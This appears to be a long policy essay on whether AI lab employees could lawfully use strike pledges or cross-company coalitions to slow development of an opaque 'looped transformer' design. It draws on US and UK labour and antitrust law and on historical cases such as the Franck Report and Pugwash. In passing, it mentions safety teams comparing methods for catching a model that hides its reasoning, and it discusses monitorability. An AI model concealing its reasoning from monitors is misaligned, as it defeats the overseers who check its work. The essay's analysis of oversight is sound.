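In the two-firm example, executives at both companies should welcome a credible pledge, because it raises what each gets from 1 to 3. An executive who already wants to hold back could also tell investors and impatient colleagues that the company can't build the model without its staff. Alexander makes a similar argument to employees who trust their leaders. He says that organising would give the company more options, including deals that executives might be unable to make themselves.

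The endorsements of the July petition suggest that some executives want outside help to slow down. But the petition asked the government to act, so Anthropic and OpenAI could support it without giving their staff any new power. Executives would be less comfortable with a strike pledge, because employees who could stop work on a looped transformer could also stop a military contract or demand higher pay, and executives could not be sure that staff would use this power only once. The companies might also disagree about whether the pledge was fair, since a developer that had already invested heavily in looped designs would lose more under it than one that had barely started.

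Executive support would have mixed effects on the pledge's credibility. It would make staff less afraid to sign, but a group that depends on its chief executive's approval might hesitate to strike if he changed his mind. A serious executive could reduce this problem by promising in writing not to dismiss anyone who joined a strike over the agreed design. The promise would make a strike more likely if the company abandoned the design, and the company would lose nothing if it kept to it. Staff would still have to decide for themselves what to demand and when to strike, because if Altman and Amodei made those decisions and their employees only announced them, the pledge would look very much like an agreement between two competitors.

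## What labour and competition law allow

If staff at OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged strike pledges, American labour law would determine whether the companies could fire those who went on strike, and competition law whether the pledges were an illegal agreement. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, is fairly optimistic on both points. He would welcome even pledges of doubtful legality, because he thinks lawsuits over them might still be in court when AI reaches human level.

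### Concerted activity

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together, whether or not they have a union. Section 7 gives them the right to form unions and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, defines concerted activity as two or more employees acting for their mutual aid or protection over terms and conditions of employment. If an employer dismisses them for it, the Board can order the company to give them back their jobs and lost pay.

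Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* reproduces a classic case in which machinists without a union walked out because their workshop was not adequately heated. The company fired them, and in 1962 the Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that the firings were illegal.

Employees can also act for people who work elsewhere. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper company stopped its staff handing out a union newsletter at the plant. The newsletter urged readers to oppose writing an anti-union law into the Texas constitution, and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company objected that it controlled neither matter, and it already paid more than the minimum. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Section 7 covers support for other employers' staff and efforts to improve working life through channels outside the employer-employee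 relationship. It reasoned that employees who help others now may get their support in a later dispute, an idea similar to a matching pledge.

*Eastex* has limits, however. The case was about a newsletter, which cost the employer far less than a strike would, and the Court warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to qualify for protection.

The Ninth Circuit's *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976) is probably the closest precedent for the pacing petition. Engineers had written jointly to members of Congress opposing easier entry for foreign engineers, which they saw as a threat to their jobs. The court agreed with the Board that their employer had broken the law by interrogating and threatening them. The pacing petition also asked the government to act, but its signatories wrote about losing control of AI rather than about threats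 to their jobs.

Employees can't normally enforce Section 7 in court themselves, so they depend on the Board. According to Littler, a law firm that represents employers, dismissals by President Trump in early 2025 left the Board with two members, too few to decide cases. The Board's acting general counsel also withdrew many memoranda that employers considered pro-union. The Senate restored a quorum that December, but only three of the five seats were filled, and one of those three terms was due to end in August 2026.

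An employer can also win a case by showing that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers over how they handled sensitive information, so Section 7 might not have protected them.

### Researchers the Act leaves out

Alexander doesn't mention that the Act excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, assign or direct other staff. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers, meaning people who shape and carry out their employer's policies, even if their work has nothing to do with labour relations. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it voted five to four to exclude professors at a private university as managers, because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted.

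Many senior researchers could count as managers rather than employees. A researcher who runs experiments on an architecture that someone else chose is probably an employee. Someone in the small group that chooses the architecture looks more like the Yeshiva professors. But the Court accepted that professionals don't become managers just by using expert judgment, and it noted that the Board had treated engineers who led project teams as employees. Job titles are little help, since OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", so the Board would look at what each person does.

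The exclusion of supervisors could make a pledge to strike harder to carry out. Suppose stopping a training run takes eight of a company's ten training engineers, and three of the ten are supervisors. At least one supervisor would have to join the strike, and the company can lawfully dismiss any who do, so their only protection is that they are hard to replace.

### How employees can lose protection

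Employees can lose protection through disloyalty, even if the Act covers them. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a pay dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The station dismissed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had disparaged their employer's product without connecting the criticism to their working conditions.

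Making that connection doesn't always help. Workers at a Jimmy John's franchise in Minnesota campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The Board sided with them, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were disloyal enough to justify dismissal. An AI researcher who warns the public that her employer's model could kill people is making a similar accusation about a much more dangerous product. She would be safer if she tied the warning to a demand about her own work, such as a right to refuse unsafe projects, and could support every factual claim.

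Employees also have little protection if they refuse one task while being paid for the rest. In 1946 a federal appeals court held that the retailer Montgomery Ward could dismiss staff who stayed at work but wouldn't process orders from a plant where others were on strike, because employees can't choose which of their duties to perform. Researchers who declined to work on a looped transformer but carried on with everything else would face the same problem. They would have a better claim if they stopped work completely.

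Even then, the strike would need a connection to the employees' working conditions. Employees who walk out purely over foreign policy, for instance, have no protection, because their employer can't settle the dispute. Alexander accepts that the danger of AI destroying the world probably isn't enough either, since it would affect everyone and isn't specific to working conditions. A strike over the automation of researchers' jobs would have a clearer connection. Strikes over auditing or safety team staffing might also qualify, if employees can show how these affect their own work.

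Even if a strike is protected, the company may hire permanent replacements and keep them when the strike ends, unless the strike is a response to the company's unfair labour practice. According to OnLabor, courts have also let employers refuse to take strikers back when the employers had legitimate business reasons for cutting the strikers' posts. A developer whose models took over some of the strikers' research might argue that those posts were no longer needed. However, an employer can't single out the most active organisers, and one court found that secretly hiring permanent replacements could be evidence of an illegal motive.

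### What a recognised union could bargain over

If a majority of staff at an American developer chose a union, the company would have to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, but usually not over its products. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended a contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain about the effects on the cleaners, but not about the decision to end the contract. It gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly.

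Building a looped transformer is a product design choice, but a union could make the company discuss redundancy pay if the model replaced researchers, and perhaps whether staff must work on it. The union would have a stronger case for bargaining over the decision to automate researchers' work. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the US Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's, and a union could argue that replacing researchers with AI is similar.

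Recognition would also restrict the union, because a recognised union can't hold out until negotiations collapse over a subject the employer has no duty to bargain over. A strike over architecture might therefore break the union's own legal duty. Informal groups have no such duty, which supports Alexander's preference for them.

### Pressure on other companies

American law also limits secondary pressure, in which a labour organisation strikes at one company to make it stop dealing with another. This limit applies to informal groups too, because "labor organization" includes any committee through which employees deal with their employer over grievances or working conditions. Calling the group a "research council", as Alexander suggests, wouldn't exempt it.

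Two US Supreme Court cases from 1982 show that the rules on political strikes are complicated. American longshoremen had refused to handle Soviet cargoes after the invasion of Afghanistan. In one case, the Court ruled that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott, which harmed an American importer with whom the union had no quarrel. In the other, it ruled that a federal court couldn't order the longshoremen back to work while an arbitrator considered whether they had broken their contract, because their argument with their employer was a labour dispute despite the political motive.

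A matching pledge probably wouldn't violate the ban on secondary pressure, because Anthropic's staff would be striking over Anthropic's own design and wouldn't be asking their employer to stop dealing with anyone. If Amazon's staff refused to run Anthropic's cloud computing until Anthropic dropped the design, that would look much more like an illegal boycott.

### Political activity in California

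California separately protects employees' political activity, whether or not it concerns working conditions. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers from controlling that activity, or threatening employees' jobs to make them adopt or drop a political position. The California Supreme Court held in 1979 that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a candidate.

A researcher in San Francisco who signs a petition to Congress should be able to rely on this protection, even if she is too senior for Section 7 to cover her. It is weaker for a demand addressed only to her employer. It probably wouldn't cover a refusal to work, and it gives her no right to publish confidential information in support of a cause.

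### Why companies fear an agreed slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually put agreements to limit output in the *per se* category. A coordinated pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that once a court treats a pause as illegal *per se*, no safety argument is likely to make it lawful.

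A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. Felstead also considers having each developer sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would test models and trigger pauses. He thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments, notices and checks that make a pause reliable would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

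Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge who accepted the same argument for frontier AI would have to explain why the Act allows it, even though competition may be much more dangerous there than in engineering.

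Some specialists think a narrow agreement could survive an antitrust challenge. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a by-product. The difference matters legally because courts are more tolerant of a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs than of one that is the whole purpose of the deal.

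A shared safety standard can also break competition law if it stops companies from doing better. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner emissions and agreed not to do better than the law required. Developers that adopted a common standard on monitorability would need to leave each company free to exceed it.

American officials have been more reassuring about coordination on safety than about coordination on the pace of development. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division,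 offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports.

That policy would help two safety teams compare a vulnerability in their models, but it wouldn't help much with an agreement on release dates or architectures, where the companies compete.

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors (American Action Forum). The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's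 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day Amodei published his first pacing essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described the case in November and mentioned no ruling.

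A successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. Suppose a court decided that an agreed slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. Because the damages could be so large, a company lawyer may advise against the agreement even if they think such a ruling is unlikely.

Legal uncertainty affects employees well before anyone sues. According to Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. The legal department may therefore refuse to let a safety researcher discuss a shared standard, even if her chief executive supports the idea.

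### The exemption for labour

Employees who agree to withhold their work are, in a sense, sellers restricting supply, and employers once used the Sherman Act against them. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity* (January 2025) cites a count in which twelve of the first thirteen successful Sherman Act suits were against unions. Congress responded to such suits with the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 6 declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and lets labour organisations pursue their legitimate aims. Section 20 restricts injunctions against strikes and peaceful persuasion in employment disputes.

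Judges read the Clayton Act narrowly, so Congress passed the Norris–LaGuardia Act in 1932. It removed most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in labour disputes, and it defined such disputes broadly. The people involved can have different employers, as long as they work in the same industry and the dispute concerns terms or conditions of employment or who represents the workers.

The Supreme Court combined these statutes into a general exemption in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). A carpenters' union had struck at the brewer Anheuser-Busch and called for a boycott of its beer because the company had given disputed work to another union. The Court held that this was not a crime under the Sherman Act. Under the ruling, judges shouldn't ask whether a union's aims are wise as long as the union acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

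A union that combines with employers to control a market can lose its exemption from antitrust law. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York joined with local contractors and manufacturers to keep out equipment made elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the union could pursue higher wages or more work on its own, but couldn't help businesses shut competitors out of a market.

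*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) concerned a claim that a union had agreed with large coal companies to impose their wage scale on smaller ones, which couldn't afford it. The Court held that a union may ask every employer for the same terms, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on others. In *Connell Construction v. Plumbers* (1975), a union had picketed a building contractor to make it hire only subcontractors with union agreements. The union didn't represent the contractor's own staff or seek to. The Court refused the exemption because the agreement restricted competition between subcontractors in ways that went beyond pay and working conditions.

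However, some agreements that restrict a product market are lawful. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Court upheld an agreement that stopped Chicago shops selling fresh meat in the evening, because the restriction was closely connected to butchers' working hours. The FTC's statement doesn't cover this kind of agreement between unions and employers. Courts developed a separate, non-statutory exemption for it, and have traditionally limited that exemption to subjects such as wages, hours and working conditions, as PYMNTS explains.

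Alexander is therefore right that, in ordinary labour disputes, negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to strike for the same severance terms, whereas their employers couldn't agree to slow their research. But his conclusion that workers can make deals to slow research when executives can't follows less easily, because the exemption was written for disputes about employment, and a deal about model design may not qualify. If the two groups then got both companies to sign a pause, as in his most ambitious scenario, the companies would be parties to the kind of agreement their lawyers fear.

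The exemption also protects employees more reliably than independent contractors. Courts have treated contractors who organise for better terms as cartels, according to *Antitrust and Organized Labor*. The FTC argued in 2025 that the exemption can cover contractors, but its statement doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. A coalition that includes freelance researchers would therefore take an extra legal risk if it organised a strike.

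### Four cases

The law protects joint letters more than other forms of coordination. Under settled law, employees below the level of supervisor or manager can jointly ask for better whistleblower terms, as "A Right to Warn" did. Lawyers can only guess whether Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers a letter about military customers or the pace of AI development, but California's protection for political activity should cover a petition to the government.

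Competition law poses little risk to either kind of letter. Asking the government to restrict competition is legal even for competitors, and a statement of opinion isn't an agreement to restrain trade. Both points are nearly settled. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the subscribers suing the companies trace the alleged coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure", a phrase from the pacing petition. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They could still use the executives' signatures as background evidence of a later private agreement.

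If staff at one company refuse to build a looped transformer but continue their other work, the company can probably dismiss them, and the law on this is fairly settled. If they stop work completely, their protection depends on whether a court accepts that the dispute concerns their working conditions. They could argue that the design would make it impossible for them to do their jobs as safety monitors, but this is a guess. Competition law is unlikely to matter, because the refusal involves no agreement with a rival company or its staff.

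A matching strike pledge is harder to judge, and no court appears to have ruled on one. Its defenders could cite *Eastex*, which protects employees who support workers at other companies, and the Norris–LaGuardia Act, which covers disputes across an industry. They could also cite *Hutcheson* to argue that judges shouldn't examine whether the aim is wise. Opponents would answer that the staffs want to control which products two competitors sell, and that a union gets its antitrust exemption for pursuing its members' own interests as workers. A pledge against automating researchers' jobs would have a better chance than one against an opaque architecture on safety grounds alone, which might fail.

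The pledge wouldn't automatically be illegal if it failed to qualify for the exemption. In *Apex Hosiery v. Leader* (1940), the Supreme Court held that even a violent sit-down strike that stopped a factory's shipments didn't break the Sherman Act, because the strikers weren't trying to control the market for stockings. The looped-transformer pledge is at greater legal risk because it is meant to make both companies drop a product at once. Alexander expects any sanctions to be weak, but a winning plaintiff could claim triple damages from the staff groups, and perhaps from individual organisers.

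If both chief executives agree to privately encourage the same pledge, they have made an agreement between competitors that uses staff to carry it out. The labour exemption wouldn't protect the executives, and under the reasoning of *Allen Bradley* the staff would probably lose it too. Among the legal questions about pledges, this one is the closest to settled.

The law is less clear if each executive acts separately and hopes the other will do the same. Companies may lawfully behave alike without an agreement, but plaintiffs would look for evidence of one in messages between the executives or in assurances carried from one staff group to the other. A written promise by Anthropic not to dismiss anyone who joined a strike over the design would, by itself, be an ordinary promise to its staff. If Anthropic gave it in return for an identical promise from OpenAI, a court could treat it as part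 of an illegal agreement.

Executives who helped too much could also break labour law. An employer may not dominate a labour organisation or give it financial or other support. Congress adopted this rule to stop companies from creating unions they controlled. A chief executive who funded a research council and drafted its demands would risk breaking it if the council dealt with the company over working conditions.

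### Britain

British law gives a recognised union fewer subjects to bargain over. Compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google DeepMind is right that it wouldn't have to bargain over military contracts, although it could agree to discuss them. Even on pay, an employer has to negotiate but doesn't have to reach an agreement.

Strike law is also stricter in Britain than in the United States, and two employees protesting with a sign would have much less protection in London than in San Francisco. A British union avoids liability for the losses a strike causes only if it acts in a trade dispute. The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and must relate mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. The union must first hold a ballot and then, since February 2026, give the employer ten days' notice.

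A 1977 case resembles the dispute at Google DeepMind. A union threatened to stop the BBC broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have been one if staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. Judges in the House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term.

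The DeepMind workers' demand for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds is therefore a better basis for a lawful strike than their demand that Google end its contracts. The right would be a term of employment, and each employee could use it on ordinary projects as well as military ones. A court might still decide that the strike was really about Israel or the United States military.

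Britain also bans secondary action, so Anthropic's London staff couldn't lawfully strike just to support staff at Google DeepMind. They would need a trade dispute with Anthropic and a ballot of their own. Unions could coordinate strikes at the two companies, with staff at each demanding the same contractual right to refuse work. Both companies would learn of the planned strikes from the ballots and notices well before anyone stopped work, which might suit staff who hope the threat alone will win them that right.

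## How far comparisons with officials and scientists of rival states hold

A safety researcher at OpenAI might trust her counterpart at Anthropic more than her own executives. Labour law treats a staff coalition as a dispute about work, and competition law may treat it as a deal between competitors, but neither explains that trust. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have studied a similar situation, in which officials of different governments agree with each other and disagree with their superiors.

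In this comparison, AI developers correspond to rival states, their leaders to governments, and their safety teams to officials who deal with a danger that both states face, like the experts who advised Washington and Moscow on nuclear weapons. Officials and scientists have tried to work across such divisions many times, but the record of what they achieved is useful here only as far as companies resemble states.

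### Coalitions between parts of governments

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye objected to the common assumption that each state acts as a unit in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974). Departments and agencies often deal directly with their counterparts abroad, and Keohane and Nye called these dealings transgovernmental when cabinets and chief executives neither control nor closely guide them. The definition therefore excludes a diplomat who reads out her minister's instructions, and it would also exclude an OpenAI researcher whose executives had sent her to negotiate a testing agreement with Anthropic.

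Meetings between heads of state don't count either. Slaughter (2004) explains in *A New World Order* that Keohane and Nye thought it odd to include leaders who depart from established policy, since leaders are entitled to change it. By the same reasoning, a deal between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei would be company policy even if their staff had suggested it.

Transgovernmental relations include coordinating policy and building coalitions. Officials coordinate policy when they settle practical matters that their superiors have left open. For example, two customs services might agree on a common form, and neither government would object. Officials build a transgovernmental coalition when they ally with part of another government against other parts of their own.

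Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic would be coordinating if they compared methods for catching a model that hides its reasoning, and they would become a coalition if they then agreed to press their executives to drop an opaque design. They would probably use the same contacts for both, so a company that tries to prevent coalitions may also restrict useful technical discussion.

Keohane and Nye named two conditions that encourage transgovernmental relations: extensive personal contacts among officials, and conflicts of interest between departments of the same government. AI developers meet both. Many of their researchers studied together or used to work at the same company. Inside each company, a safety team that wants another month of tests clashes with a product team that has promised customers a launch. These conditions help explain why safety staff have looked for allies at rival companies,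 but we can't infer from them whether such alliances succeed.

International organisations can help officials find allies. They influence how governments define a problem, bring together agencies with similar interests and give those agencies somewhere to press their case. Keohane and Nye cite a United Nations report that found many ministers using them this way. An agriculture minister might argue through the UN's food agency for something that contradicted his own government's policy towards the UN. METR and the Frontier Model Forum could bring safety teams together in a similar way, although the companies run the Forum and decide what METR may see.

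Two of Keohane and Nye's cases suggest that a coalition can benefit one side much more than the other. One involved the United States weather bureau and Canada, and the other American military bases in Spain. In both, the US government was divided while the less powerful country had a relatively unified policy. Canada and Spain could therefore work with one part of the American government against another, while Washington had fewer divisions to exploit in return. Keohane and Nye add that Israel and Nationalist China also used American divisions to compensate for having less power.

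The same could happen between AI developers. Anthropic's staff and executives largely agreed about the July petition, whereas OpenAI's safety staff have had open conflicts with their leadership. A coalition of the two staffs might slow OpenAI down while changing little at Anthropic. OpenAI's executives would have some reason to see it as a tool of their competitor, even if every member wanted both companies to slow down. The coalition could reduce this suspicion by asking each company for something its leaders don't want to give.

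Coalitions may also have more influence after leaders have made the main decision. *The International Energy Agency*, a study of the organisation through which oil-importing countries prepare for shortages, found that governments bargained over the major decisions and that the United States had the most influence. Coalitions among national agencies, or between those agencies and the organisation's own staff, often mattered in carrying the decisions out. This suggests that safety staff would struggle to get two chief executives to agree on a slowdown, but might have more influence over how companies keep a promise they have already made, such as the one to embed outside evaluators.

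### Leaders with two audiences and experts with one view

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) argues that a leader who negotiates abroad must also win approval at home, and that a move that helps with one may hurt the other. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In Putnam's account, each policy already had supporters within its own government, but they were too weak to win until other countries demanded it too. Applied to AI developers, his theory predicts that safety staff will succeed most easily when a rival's executives are asking for the same thing. It also predicts that executives will use their staff's discontent in negotiations by telling a rival that their researchers won't accept less. However, a president may need a legislature to ratify a treaty, while Altman doesn't need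 his employees' consent unless enough of them would refuse the work or leave.

Experts can also influence leaders by explaining what the problem is. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) called networks of such experts epistemic communities. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim, and governments turn to them when uncertain about a technical issue. On this theory, safety researchers should have most influence on monitorability, because many at rival companies agree about what threatens it, and less on pacing, where even the petition's signatories disagreed about whether a slowdown would be needed. The theory may fit AI developers less well than governments, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist are researchers themselves and don't need their staff to explain the problem. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*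 (Cross, 2013) criticizes most research on these communities for looking narrowly at groups of scientists. That research therefore offers little guidance about experts inside competing companies.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In 1945 some of the scientists working on the atomic bomb tried to change how the United States would use it. Their position resembled that of an AI developer's safety team, because they understood the technology better than most of the officials who would decide, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public. But they all worked for one side, so they weren't a transgovernmental coalition.

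James Franck, a German-born physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had helped develop the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. The other six members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. All seven signed the Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and deprive the United States of the trust it needed to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

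Franck took the report to Washington, hoping to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Officials told him Stimson was away, so he left it with Stimson's office. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, added a note pointing out that the report didn't mention the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended, on 1 June, that the United States use the bomb on Japan without warning. Four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, then considered a demonstration, but advised on 16 June that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

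Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition asking him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The final version was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test, and had 70 signatures from Chicago, including Szilard's. Oppenheimer didn't allow it to circulate at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and built the bomb.

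Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, to send through official channels. Compton passed it on five days later, and it reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, on 25 July. That day the army issued its order to bomb Japan as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves held the petition until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, which filed it. Truman never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

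Compton also forwarded a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 26% favoured a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 13% opposed any military use in that war. The largest group, 46%, chose "a military demonstration in Japan", followed by another chance to surrender. Some may have taken this to mean bombing a city, and others an empty target. Compton could honestly tell Washington that most of the scientists accepted some military use, even though many thought they had voted for restraint.

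Slow delivery was only part of the reason the petition failed. If Truman had read it in July, he would still have had the opposite advice from Stimson's committee and from more senior scientists. The signatories also had little leverage left. The plutonium bomb worked and the material for the first attacks was nearly ready, so it was too late for the Chicago scientists to gain much by refusing to work. They had been much harder to replace in 1943, but many of them feared then that Germany would get the bomb first. A staff coalition at an AI developer could lose its leverage in the same way if it waits until a model is almost finished.

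The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge. Other groups also opposed the bill, so the scientists were only partly responsible for this outcome. The signatories of the 2026 petition began with the advantage of speaking openly, because their petition was public from the first day and no official could delay it.

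### Pugwash and arms control

Scientists from the rival states began meeting regularly in July 1957, when 22 participants from ten countries gathered in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Szilard and Rabinowitch were among them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to a bomb, helped organise the Pugwash conferences for decades.

Participants attended as individuals, although the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission. This made the Soviet scientists less independent but also more useful, since Western participants could expect the arguments they made to reach the Soviet government. Some Americans also had access to their own country's leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser early the next year.

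The test-ban negotiations provide some of the clearest evidence that Pugwash ideas reached governments. The United States wanted inspectors to check suspicious earth tremors inside the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be spies. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations as a partial solution. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered Kennedy three of them, but the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The scientists had influenced the negotiations but had little effect on the final terms of the 1963 treaty, which didn't ban underground tests, the only kind for which the stations were needed.

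Their influence is harder to isolate in the case of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. From 1964 American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that such defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. In 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected the argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in person. Pugwash may have helped to change minds in Moscow over the next five years, but the Soviet Union also had trouble with its own defensive system and wanted to limit the one the United States was starting to build.

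Adler (1992) traces the ABM agreement to the ideas of American arms-control experts, which their government adopted as the basis for negotiating with the Soviets. On this account, the experts succeeded because a powerful government took up their proposal. Adler also argues that the experts belonged to several factions with some common ground and shared opponents. This is encouraging for staff coalitions, whose members disagree about how dangerous AI is and what companies should do about it, because they may need to agree only on one proposal that executives or lawmakers could adopt.

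### Carrying out an agreement

Officials can often carry out what they agree with their counterparts. Slaughter's main example is the Basel Committee, which the central-bank governors of the G-10, a group of rich countries, created in 1974 without a treaty. Its standards have no legal force of their own, but its members can apply them at home because they regulate banks. Its 1988 rules on how much capital banks must hold sharply affected the availability of credit in the largest economies. A safety lead usually has no such authority and can recommend delaying a model, but an executive decides. This makes a staff coalition harder, because two safety leads can promise each other little more than to give the same advice.

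Engineers who train a model have more practical power than safety researchers who only write reports, because they could delay a training run before their leaders decide what to do. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, at first refused to put Canadian forces on the same level of alert as American ones. His defence minister, Douglas Harkness, told the military chiefs to prepare quietly while he kept asking for permission. Diefenbaker agreed on 24 October. Whether Harkness exceeded his authority is still disputed, but the case shows that people who control an operation can change what happens before their leader decides.

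Unlike rival states, companies also have a government above them. An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at once, so a staff coalition wouldn't have to restrain them by itself indefinitely. This makes a coalition easier only if the government is willing to help, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown. The advantage also doesn't extend across borders, since no government can order both OpenAI and DeepSeek to stop. The comparison with rival states is most accurate for competition between American and Chinese developers, where staff have made the least progress.

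States can lawfully agree to build fewer weapons, but companies that agree to develop fewer models may be colluding illegally. Arms-control officials who reach a private understanding can give it to their leaders to sign. Safety leads at rival AI companies can't be sure their leaders could legally sign one, even if those leaders liked the idea, so they would find it harder to turn an understanding into a binding agreement.

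### What members can lose

An American weapons scientist could hardly have taken a job in the Soviet programme, but an OpenAI researcher can move to Anthropic within a month. This mobility makes a coalition easier to start, because people who change employers often keep friends at the old company and so may already have the trust that Pugwash participants built over years of conferences. Staff also have other employers to go to if their own punishes them. But members may change jobs before an understanding has any effect, and their successors may not share it.

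Shareholdings make a coalition harder for AI employees than for Soviet officials, who owned no shares that rose in value when their country built more missiles. Suppose an AI researcher owns $4 million of her company's shares and expects a six-month delay to reduce their value by 15%. Supporting the delay would cost her $600,000. She might lose less if the rival delayed too, although investors could still mark down both companies. Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and kept shares in both would have less reason to care which was ahead, but most employees probably don't own shares in both.

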